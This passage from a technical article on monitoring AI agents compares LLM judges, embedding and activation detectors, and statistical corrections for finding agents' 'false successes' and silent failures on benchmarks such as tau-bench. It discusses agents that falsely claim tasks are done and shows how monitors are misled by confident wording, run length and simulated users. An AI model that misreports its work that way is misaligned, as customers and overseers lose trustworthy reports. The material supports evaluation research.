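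Confident wording can't explain all of the judges' errors on tau2-bench, though. Hiding the last message helped Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini somewhat, but no judge got far above chance, even when Advani removed all of the agent's prose. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) offers another explanation for the original tau-bench. Success there depends on the final state of the database, and some tasks require no change at all. A correct refusal and a failure to act can therefore end with the same polite hand-off, and the transcript may not show whether the agent succeeded.

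That explanation works less well for the judges that had the task specification, since they could compare the agent's calls with the expected ones. Sonnet 4.5's score rose only from 0.576 to 0.632 with the specification. Advani concludes that judges have the information but fail to use it. However, he cut tool arguments to 200 characters and tool results to 300 when he converted runs to text. If the judges also received this shortened text, they may have lacked some of the evidence.

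In a larger randomised experiment, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) had three judges assess code patches with and without the agent's closing message. Adding the message did not significantly change how often any of the judges accepted patches that failed their tests. The acceptance rate changed by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. The judges could read the code, which may have made them less dependent on the agent's account of it. Li also compared a message with no message, whereas Advani compared a confident message with an admission of failure.

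For AppWorld, where the agents write no closing message, Advani suggests that judges mistake long sequences of actions for completed work. The evidence for this is thinner. On the easiest tasks, false successes were shorter than honest failures, averaging 23 calls against 37, so a preference for long runs would have made them look less complete.

### What a 10% flag rate hides

Advani also compared the tree classifier with the best judge, Sonnet 4.5 without the last message, with each flagging the most suspicious 10% of its runs.

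| Detector | Recall | Precision | False successes in its test set (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree classifier | 72% | 50% | about 7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 58% | about 45% |

He concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review. But the last column, calculated from the other two and the flag rate, shows that the test sets had very different shares of false successes. In the judge's set, 45% of the runs were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs would have had a recall of only 22%. The judge's higher precision is also misleading, because flagging runs at random would have had a precision of 45%.

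The judge and the classifier can be compared on a hypothetical 1,000 runs, 70 of them false successes. The judge's figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 7.6%, so it would catch about 9 of the 70 and raise about 71 false alarms, for a precision of 11%. The classifier would flag 100 runs and catch about 50 false successes. It would still perform much better, but its test data also contained the easily recognised telecoms successes, while Advani had balanced the judge's set across domains.

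The classifier also had hundreds of labelled false successes to learn from, and the judges had none. When it had no labels from the domain in which Advani tested it, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.70, not much above Sonnet 4.5's best result. A team with no labelled runs of its own should expect something closer to that than to 0.85. Even so, the classifier needs about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds, so a team can afford to score all its traffic. (Advani also combined the two scores, for a small gain.)

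### Judges from 2026

Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025. Later studies on the same family of benchmarks suggest that some newer judges do better. However, these studies test judges on all failed runs, including honest failures, which should be easier to detect.

Li asked four judges to grade 1,240 tau-bench conversations by two older agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict is (1 + r − f)/2, where r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. This gives about 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5, about 0.62 for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 0.57 for GPT-6 Sol. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports an AUROC on tau2-bench of 0.73 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it could read the tool calls and the customer's goal, and 0.49 when it read only the conversation and rated how satisfied the customer would be. The 25 agent configurations in that study varied widely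 in ability, so part of the 0.73 could come from recognising weak agents.

GPT-6 Sol scored low because it rejected 79% of successful conversations, not because it trusted confident agents. It accepted only 7% of failed conversations. Nearly a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successes cited a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule very often, but the benchmark doesn't check it. As a result, GPT-6 Sol placed GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead of Claude on retail tasks, where the benchmark had it 9 points behind.

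Smaller judges still accept most failures. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini passed 929 of 1,007 tau2-bench runs that the benchmark had failed. But some of those passes may have been right. Im and a second annotator labelled 120 runs by hand, and their labels imply that the agent handled the task correctly in roughly a quarter of the runs the benchmark failed. If the share is similar in Advani's data, many of his false successes were not faults. An accurate judge would then be penalised for passing those runs, while a classifier could learn to reproduce the benchmark's mistakes.

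The hand-labelled runs included 11 in which the agent changed the database when company policy forbade it. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, and the strongest of Im's three judges passed 6. The strongest judge caught all 11 when its prompt included the policy document, but it also failed most of the correct runs.

Letting a judge investigate may help more than a longer prompt. On computer-use tasks in *AgentHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 68.6% with a direct prompt and 80.9% when it worked through the coding agent Codex. (For yes-or-no verdicts, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC.) False information from others can still mislead such judges. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the run because of a false note from an "expert" that contradicted this finding.

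### An update that changes only the closing message

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests. It succeeds in 850, admits failure in 100 and falsely claims success in 50. An update then makes the agent claim success in every closing message but changes none of its actions. The number of failed tasks stays at 150, but all 150 are now false successes. This is a regression because 100 more customers wrongly believe their problem is solved.

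If the judge flagged all 100 honest failures before the update, and confident wording now changes 24% of those verdicts, as in the rewriting test, the judge would flag 24 fewer runs and the team's dashboard would show an improvement. The classifier's flags would correctly increase, but if it detected only 20% of the 100 new false successes, it would add only 20 flags.

Like the refund classifier that learned "all set", this one may flag more successful runs after the update, because phrases such as "has been" and "successfully" become more common in the 850 successful runs. If its false-alarm rate on those runs rose from 5% to 10%, it would flag about 42 more runs with nothing wrong. Advani did not rewrite any successful runs, so the size of this effect is unknown. For an agent that never fails, these would be the only new flags, and the team would mistake them for a regression.

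Updates rarely change only an agent's wording, and when a team moves to a stronger model, the remaining failures may also become more convincing. On the same tasks, three of Li's four judges accepted failed conversations more often when the agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it was the weaker GPT-4o, by 17 to 23 percentage points. Li found the same tendency across 35 coding agents when the judges could read only the patch, so a better closing message can't be the only reason.

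## Length, simulated users and coherence as misleading signals

Advani's rewriting test changed only a closing message. An update to an agent, or to the way a team tests it, can also change how long the runs are and what the customer says. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif measured how much such properties contribute to a detector's results. Their text detector did worse than simply counting the agent's steps. In one comparison, the text detector's performance fell almost to chance when they changed only the model that played the customer.

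### Support runs that fail without an error

Naagarajan and Streif study silent failures, in which the agent misses its goal but nothing crashes. This category is broader than false success because the agent need not claim to have finished. For their test set, SILENT-Bench, they had Llama 3.1 8B serve simulated airline and retail customers on tau-bench, where the final state of the database determines success.

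The main set has 660 runs, four attempts at each of 165 tasks, with Qwen 2.5 32B playing the customer. The agent succeeded in only 64 runs, 46 on airline tasks and 18 on retail tasks. In most of the failed runs, it stopped before finishing the task, often after transferring the customer to a human.

The text detector needs no examples of failure. A small embedding model converts the agent's messages in each run into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. Averaging the lists from successful runs gives a reference c. A run with list v then gets the score

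1 − (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖),

which is its cosine distance from the reference. To score a successful run, the researchers first leave it out of the average.

Another detector works in the same way but uses the agent's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Just before each step t, the researchers record the activations hₜ of the model's last layer. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of each of the d activations over the successful runs, the step's score is

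zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d.

The run's score is the highest zₜ of any step. A team that uses a model through an API usually can't run this detector, because it can't access the activations.

For comparison, the researchers also scored runs by transcript length and by number of steps, which require no information about what the agent wrote or did. The table gives the AUROCs on the main set.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail | All runs, adjusted for length |
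|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 | – |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 | – |
| Distance in text | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 | 0.543 |
| Distance in activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 | 0.679 |
| Judge (Mistral Small 24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 | – |

### What run length measures

On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before giving up, so run length helped identify failures. On retail tasks, failed runs were, if anything, slightly shorter. The retail figure of 0.456 is indistinguishable from chance, because with only 18 successes its standard error is about 0.07. A length threshold chosen on airline runs would probably not help on retail runs.

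The figures for all runs also depend on the mix of domains. Most successes are airline runs and most failures are retail runs, so 53% of the pairs behind each AUROC compare a retail failure with an airline success. If retail runs are generally longer than airline runs, length will seem to predict failure even if it doesn't within either domain. The mix probably also explains why the text detector scores lower on all runs combined than on either domain alone.

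Run length can also be misleading for coding agents, because hard tasks cause both longer runs and more failures. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones for two widely used agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks and found that every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

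This comparison is confounded too, because it is between different agents, and the better ones may simply work more thoroughly. Isolating the effect of length would require repeated runs by the same agent on the same task, but the data contain only one run per agent on each task. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length alone as a sign of failure.

A detector that treats long runs as suspicious could give the faulty version of the refund agent lower suspicion scores, because skipping the eligibility check makes a run one step shorter. If an update made the agent confirm each step with the customer, the scores would rise although nothing had gone wrong.

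A step's position can be just as misleading when a detector has to name the step where a run went wrong. In three groups of SILENT-Bench runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. When an agent gives up, their labelling rule marks the step where it did so, usually the last one. Among failures where replaying the run confirmed that a particular action had made the goal unreachable, the best fixed position was correct 44% of the time and a random guess 43%.

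### Changing only the customer

In an earlier set of 165 runs, GPT-4o played the customer, and the text detector reached an AUROC of 0.805. Naagarajan and Streif then generated 150 runs with Qwen as the customer, again with random sampling turned off in the agent. The text detector's AUROC fell to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

Deleting the customer's lines would not have prevented the fall, because the text detector already receives only the agent's messages, and the customer influences what the agent writes. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o serve both simulated and human customers on tau-bench's retail tasks. Simulated customers used polite phrases such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for human customers. The agent also used such phrases more often with simulated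 customers, in 52.0% of its messages compared with 41.1% with humans. A detector that measures distance from typical wording could respond to this difference even if the agent did its job equally well.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the two sets contain only 21 and 13 successes. By a rough calculation, the fall is nearly three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the fall may not occur in every domain. On airline runs alone, the text detector scored 0.745 with Qwen as the customer and about 0.77 with GPT-4o, under slightly more lenient scoring. Most of the fall must therefore come from the retail runs, which include very few successes, or from comparisons between the domains.

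The activation detector's apparent immunity depends on using each run's highest step score, a rule the researchers chose in advance. When they averaged all the step scores instead, its AUROC fell from 0.762 to 0.651 between the same two sets.

The simulated customer also affects how often the agent succeeds. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a larger effect on tau2-bench, where GLM-4.5-Air completed 57.0% of retail tasks with Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. A team that upgraded its agent and simulated customer together could easily mistake an easier customer for a better agent. Rankings varied less than scores. On telecoms tasks, the four models in the *Rufus-Air* comparison kept the same order with all three customers, so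 comparing two versions of an agent with the same simulated customer can still be informative.

A simulated customer can distort the results even if it stays unchanged. In nearly a quarter of the successful runs in *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated customer broke the rules for its role. Failures with simulated customers can also have different causes from failures with human ones. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with each kind of customer and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with humans. A detector's recall on simulated customers may therefore not apply to real ones.

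### Adjusting the scores for length

To check whether a detector does more than track length, Naagarajan and Streif used ordinary least squares to fit a line that predicts a run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length:

score = a + b · log(length) + residual.

The residual is the part of the score that length doesn't predict. For example, if the line predicts 0.40 for runs of a certain length and one of them scores 0.55, its residual is 0.15. The researchers then recalculated the AUROC with residuals in place of scores.

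The adjustment lowered the text detector's AUROC only from 0.551 to 0.543, but that detector was already close to chance. The activation detector fell from 0.787 to 0.679, losing more than a third of its lead over chance. Some of its dependence on length probably comes from the scoring method. A run's score is that of its most unusual step, so a longer run has more chances to score high even if nothing goes wrong.

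The adjusted figures are also imperfect measures of skill. If agents take more steps because they are failing, the adjustment removes some real evidence of failure along with the confounding. A single regression line also fits the two domains poorly because length relates to failure differently in each.

Regression on length also can't correct biased labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that when the correctness labels and the detector's scores both depend on answer length, the AUROC is systematically wrong. SILENT-Bench avoids this because its labels come from the database. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a judge supplied the labels, and answer length detected a Llama model's factual errors with an average AUROC of 0.671. Semantic entropy, a much more elaborate method that measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, reached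 0.773. If the judge favoured answers of a certain length, some of length's apparent success at detecting errors came from that bias.

The activation detector was much weaker on failures with no surface sign. Naagarajan and Streif tested it on 73 failures in which no tool call had returned an error, together with 62 successes. Its AUROC was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720). The text detector's AUROC was 0.582, which is compatible with chance.

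All the results on the main set use the same 64 successful runs, both as the reference and as the successes in the test. The activation detector's score of 0.787 has a 95% interval of 0.708 to 0.857. This interval may be too narrow, because the agent attempted each task four times and some successes probably share a task. The researchers describe leaving only the run being scored out of the reference, so other successful attempts at the same task would remain in it and make that run look more typical than it should.

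### A judge that failed almost every run

Deployed systems often rely on a judge to monitor an agent, so Naagarajan and Streif also tested Mistral Small 24B as a judge. It received each full transcript and rated how likely the run was to have failed, from 0 to 100. It scored 640 of the 660 runs at 100, including all 64 successful runs, and the other 20 at 0.

These verdicts were still correct 87% of the time because 90% of the runs had failed. But the false-alarm rate f was 1 and the recall r was 0.97. The judge would be useless for detecting a regression because, by the flag-rate identity, it would flag 100% of runs from an agent that never failed and 97% of runs from one that always failed.

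Such coarse ratings could hide a useful ranking, so the researchers also asked for a yes-or-no verdict and used the probability that the model assigned to "failed". This produced 642 different values, but the AUROC was only 0.433, with a 95% interval from 0.358 to 0.501. On average, the model gave successful runs a slightly higher probability of failure (0.955) than failed ones (0.937).

Naagarajan and Streif caution that the result applies to one judge with one prompt and is not an upper limit for judges in general. A judge that had the task specification and could query the database would be solving a different problem, one that takes more resources. Li's results support this caution, since Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished successes from failures on tau-bench much better than chance.

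### Wrong answers that stay the same

Some monitors score the quality of a model's reasoning, for example whether it contradicts itself or gives a different answer when asked again. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether such scores give warning when accuracy falls during a conversation. The models called no tools, but an agent builds up a similar history of its own messages over a long run.

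His first experiment used 48 arithmetic problems whose details the user reveals one message at a time, a format from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). Each model answered once with the full conversation and once with only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with the full conversation and 43 with only the user's messages. Mistral 7B went from 3 to 17. Llama 4 Scout went from 41 to 46, but that difference could be due to chance.

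*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely cause, called context pollution. When a model receives its own past replies, errors in them can carry over into later ones. But deleting a model's earlier text can also hurt its performance. Claude Code got worse when a bug cleared its earlier reasoning, which explained why it had made its edits. The arithmetic problems were different because the user's messages contained everything the model needed.

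For a second experiment, Şenol wrote 100-turn conversations in which the user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse or payments from a budget, and asks one question per turn. A program calculates each correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations, at difficulty levels he set separately for each model. In one arm, the model kept the full conversation, and in the other it received only the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

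With the full conversation, all three models answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly, but only about 10% of those after turn 20. With the summary, accuracy over the same later turns averaged between 65% and 71%. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because it also occurred in conversations whose questions stayed easy. The summary shortens the prompt, removes the model's earlier replies and corrects its errors all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change matters most.

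For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol collected three replies to every prompt in the full-conversation arm, which let him calculate three quality scores that don't require the correct answer.

| Measure | What it captures | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is correct | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | How often the three answers agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | How rarely a reasoning step contradicts the one before | 0.54 | 0.47 |
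| Stability | How similar the reasoning is across the three replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose while accuracy fell sharply, and coherence hardly changed. In a separate analysis, Şenol arranged the arithmetic results into a sequence that switched partway from the user's messages alone to the full conversation. After the switch, accuracy fell, but coherence and stability rose for GPT-4o-mini, and stability rose for Llama 4 Scout.

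A model can reason correctly from a wrong starting point. Suppose a warehouse holds 60 crates, 40 more arrive, and the model gives the new total as 90. If it keeps using that figure, three replies to the next question may all start from 90 and reach the same wrong answer, with no contradiction between their steps. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample a self-consistent error.

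### Why the alarms missed the collapse

Monitors usually raise an alarm when a quality score falls. Stability rose, so an alarm with a threshold low enough not to trigger it in the first five turns would not have gone off later. Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved. It eventually fell, but slowly and only after most of the accuracy was gone.

A monitor could instead raise an alarm whenever stability rises or falls. It might then detect the rise from 0.94 to 0.98, but an improved model that gave the same correct answer every time could also cause that rise. Like the T² test on behavioural fingerprints, this alarm can't distinguish a better model from a worse one.

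Şenol counted a score as an early warning only if it triggered an alarm within 33 turns of a change and before an accuracy monitor did, raised few false alarms when nothing had changed, and met these conditions across models. No score did. The collapse began at the first turn, so a monitor had no healthy period to use as a baseline.

Şenol therefore also tested conversations with the correct summary, where accuracy was steady until he deliberately made the questions harder. The detector, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up how far a score falls below its baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The original setup couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34. After the results were in, he tried a version without this delay. Across the three models, the coherence score triggered an alarm in time in 18 of 54 conversations with a change, and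 falsely in 1 of 36 without one. Coherence and accuracy both triggered alarms in 14 of the conversations with a change, but coherence did so first in only 4 of those.

Part of the difficulty is that a single conversation contains little data. If accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ after it, a test on n independent answers with a 5% false-alarm probability has an 80% chance of detecting the drop only if

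p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.645 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √n,

where σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)), and σ₁ is the same expression with p₁. Starting from an accuracy of 0.8, a window of 20 turns can reveal a drop of about 0.24. Checking after every turn from 34 to 100, with a correction for the repeated checks, raises this to 0.38. The changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so even a monitor with all the correct answers would often have missed them.

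The models are also weak by 2026 standards. Şenol left out the stronger Gemma 4 31B because even his hardest questions were too easy for it. The 100-turn figures for stability and consistency come from GPT-4o-mini alone. A better model might lose track of the state later or less often.

Combining six conversations lowers the smallest drop that a single check can detect from 0.24 to about 0.10, provided that someone knows the correct answers. More data would not help a monitor that checks for a fall in stability, because a larger sample would only measure the rise in stability more precisely.

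## Separating the fault from what travels with it

An update can raise a detector's flag rate by making runs longer or replies curter, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before. Testers can prevent some of this when they design the comparison, and remove some of the rest afterwards with statistical adjustment or human labels. Design comes first because it takes the least effort and relies on the fewest assumptions.

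### Keeping the rest of the comparison fixed

Both versions of the agent should attempt the same tasks, which also makes McNemar's test possible. They should serve the same simulated customer, because a change of customer alone can ruin a text detector. The judge should also be the same model with the same prompt, but that model may become unavailable. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A team should therefore keep its old runs as well as their scores, so that a new judge can grade both the old runs and the new ones.

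When a judge compares two replies, the tester should randomise which comes first. In Ayyagari's test, reversing the order did not change the winner, and verdicts flipped between repeats at almost the same rate in both orders (2.86% and 2.89%). But the two models clearly differed in quality, and Ayyagari does not rule out that order affects near ties, which are common when both replies come from versions of one agent. The tester should also remove version names from the judge's input so that a newer-sounding name can't influence the verdict.

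The tester must know which version produced each run. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) retrained a Qwen model to write shorter Korean replies with fewer lists and headings. For some measurements, the test software took the model's name from its own settings, not from the server that produced the replies. Han had reused the same local connection for different models, so the records are not proof of which model wrote which replies.

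Two rounds of testing rarely agree exactly, even when everything is held constant. The tester should therefore also compare the baseline with itself by running it several times on the same tasks and grading each set of runs. If the flag rate varies by 2 points between these repeats, a 2-point rise in the candidate is weak evidence of a regression. Grading one set of runs repeatedly shows how much of this variation comes from the judge, and that amount differs greatly between judges. With random sampling turned off, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one of Ayyagari's benchmarks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari recommends grading at least five times.

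Comparing the baseline with itself measures only random variation. A judge that marks down curt replies penalizes both copies of the baseline equally, so its bias doesn't show up until the baseline is compared with a curter candidate.

Testing additional versions can help show which part of an update caused a change. After training in the new style, Han's model was slightly more likely to answer ambiguous social questions when it should have replied "unknown", with an average rise of 0.82 points over three training runs. When Han repeated the training on the same prompts with unedited answers, the rate fell by 1.53 points, so further training on these prompts could not by itself explain the rise. Similarly, a team that replaces an agent's model and prompt together can test the new model with the old prompt.

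### Matching the lengths

Some differences are part of the update, so the design can't remove them. Suppose no run contains a fault, but a judge flags 5% of short runs and 25% of long ones, whichever version produced them. If the candidate produces more long runs, the judge will flag a larger share of its runs even though it has not regressed.

| Version | Share of long runs | Flagged, short runs | Flagged, long runs | Overall flag rate |
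|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 5% | 25% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9% |
| Candidate | 60% | 5% | 25% | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17% |

Stratification removes the difference. The tester calculates the flag rate separately for short and long runs, then averages the two rates using the same weights for both versions. With weights from the baseline's mix of 80% short and 20% long runs, both versions have a flag rate of 9%. The method needs enough runs of each length from both versions. If the candidate produced only three short runs, their flag rate would be mostly noise, but it would still get 80% of the weight.

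Regression can handle several properties at once. A simple version for this example is

log-odds of a flag = b₀ + b₁ · (1 if candidate) + b₂ · (1 if long),

where the log-odds of a probability x is log(x/(1 − x)). Here b₂ is 1.85 and b₁ is 0, so the version makes no difference once the model accounts for length. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) uses a linear regression of this kind to adjust a judge's scores. Unlike stratification, a regression can give an answer even where the versions' lengths hardly overlap, but that answer then depends on the assumed shape of the length effect. The effect can also differ between kinds of task, as it did between airline and retail runs, in which case the tester should fit each kind separately.

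The best-known adjustment of this type comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate. Long replies won too often. Dubois and colleagues therefore modelled the probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x as

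logistic(θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ).

The θ terms represent the general ability of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their replies, σ is its standard deviation, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a reply that is already much longer gains little from further length. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γₓ. The researchers set the length term to zero and average over the instructions to get the adjusted win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both replies had the same length.

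GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its win rate against its own usual replies should be 50%. Telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%, and telling it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. After adjustment, the win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous replies, from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the p-value for the improvement was 0.07.

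The adjustment can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 replies and cut most of them down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and adjusted it to 25.9%. The published version limits how much the length term can explain, which reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. A stratified alternative, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter replies, was much easier to game and raised the win rate by about 41 points.

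An agent could produce the same pattern without anyone trying to cheat. If an update makes the agent give up early on difficult requests, its failed runs will be short and its successful ones of normal length. Adjusting for length would then hide some of the failures.

Later methods are more flexible. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses Bayesian regression to estimate a model's quality and a judge's biases together, with an uncertainty for each. It demonstrates this on simulated data. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lowers the scores of long answers and raises those of short ones, but an answer with a safety-critical error always scores zero. A team could similarly exempt the agent's most serious faults from any adjustment.

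### When the length comes from the fault

Now suppose that every long run in the earlier example is long because the agent got stuck and repeated the same tool call. The fault rate then triples, from 20% in the baseline to 60% in the candidate. The judge catches a quarter of these loops (r = 0.25) and flags 5% of the other runs (f = 0.05), so the flag-rate identity gives 9% for the baseline and 17% for the candidate, as before. If the tester matches the lengths, both versions again get 9%, but this time the adjustment hides a real regression.

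When no run contained a fault, length was a confounder. It differed between the versions and changed the judge's verdicts but had nothing to do with whether the agent was at fault. In the looping case, length is an effect of the fault and part of the evidence for it. The flags and lengths are identical in the two cases, so no calculation using only those numbers can distinguish them. The tester has to find out why the runs got longer, for example by reading some of them or counting repeated tool calls.

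(Terminology varies. In causal inference, a confounder usually affects both the thing being changed and the outcome, while a property that the change itself alters is a mediator. Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses their method but calls length a confounding factor.)

Adjusting for properties fixed before the run began, such as the type of request, is safer because the agent's faults can't have caused them. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adjusted for question length, and none of its 45 models moved more than one place in the ranking.

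Reply length is riskier to adjust for, because longer replies may be better. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges gave higher scores to longer replies, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same replies. Either the longer replies were better, or people and judges shared a preference for length. If they were better, adjusting for length would have removed a real difference in quality from the scores.

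Han's experiment shows how hard it can be to choose the right comparison. After style training, the median reply was 152 characters long, down from at least 1,329. The model was also about 22 percentage points less likely to include warnings that Korean industry rules call for in investment advice, such as the warning that customers can lose money. To measure how much of this came from length, Han set the reply length directly and compared the two models at each setting. The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters and above, and was within the margin of error at 200 characters and below.

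Brevity therefore accounts for most of the loss, and the model may be nearly as able to give the warnings as before. But customers receive the short replies, so a length-adjusted figure of 3 to 5 points would greatly understate what they have lost. The decision to release therefore depends on the raw figure, though the adjusted one helps to diagnose the cause. Short replies can still include the warnings. When Han later trained the model specifically to include them, it did so 60 to 82 points more often than the original model at every length setting, and its replies were still shorter than the original's.

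*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) compares a judge and a classifier on the same change. The researchers suppressed internal features linked to empathy in a Gemma model and measured how empathetic its replies were. For one kind of empathy, the score from the judge, GPT-4o, fell by 0.40 points, but after adjusting for reply length the drop was only 0.13 points and no longer statistically significant. The classifier didn't favour longer replies, and its score still fell after the adjustment. The researchers therefore rely on the classifier, but warn that suppressing the features also changed the length of the replies, so adjusting for length can't rule out other side effects.

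### Correcting the flag rate with human labels

Human labels show directly how often the judge is wrong, so the tester need not know whether length, tone or something else misled it. Solving the flag-rate identity, q = f + (r − f)·p, for the fault rate gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form, with the condition that r exceeds f. The tester grades all the runs with the judge, has people label some of them, and estimates r from the labelled faulty runs and f from the labelled fault-free ones.

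The flag rate of the refund agent's curter version rose to 0.205, although its fault rate stayed at 10%. Labels from the candidate would give a recall of r = 0.70 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.15, so the estimated fault rate would be (0.205 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15) = 0.10, which is correct. If the team used f = 0.05 from the baseline's labels instead, it would get (0.205 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) ≈ 0.24, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected flag rate is.

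Fiedler recommends estimating r − f for each version and checking that the values are similar before sharing labels between versions. This check is necessary but not sufficient. If a new style raised r and f by 0.10 each, r − f would stay the same, but a rate corrected with the old values would be too high by 0.10 / (r − f), or about 15 points for this judge. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, r − f did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

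Labelling both versions removes this bias but can leave a very wide margin of error. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate variance, which for faults is

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²,

where n is the number of runs with only a judge's verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled fault-free and faulty runs. A small r − f makes the whole expression large. In Fiedler's biology case, the judge's r − f for Gemma was only 0.09, so the correction multiplied errors in the other figures by about 11. With separate labels for each model, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −64 to +53 points.

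More judged runs would not help much, because they reduce only the first term. Lee and colleagues therefore ask when the correction is better than estimating the fault rate from the human labels alone. Under their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on faulty and fault-free runs must be right about 93% of the time when 10% of runs are faulty. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition for that task, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

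The correction still brought the average bias close to zero on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models that Lee and colleagues examined. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to detect most regressions.

### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data more efficiently. The tester measures how far the judge's flag rate exceeds the true fault rate in a random sample of labelled runs, then subtracts that excess from the flag rate on the other runs. This replaces estimating r and f.

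Suppose the judge flags 20.5% of 1,000 runs from the candidate. People label another 200 randomly chosen runs and find faults in 24 (12%), while the judge flags 46 of the same 200 (23%), which is 11 points too high. The corrected estimate of the candidate's fault rate is 20.5 − 11 = 9.5%. The labels alone would have given 12%, but the judge flagged a larger share of the labelled runs than of the other 1,000, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain more faults than usual.

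A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

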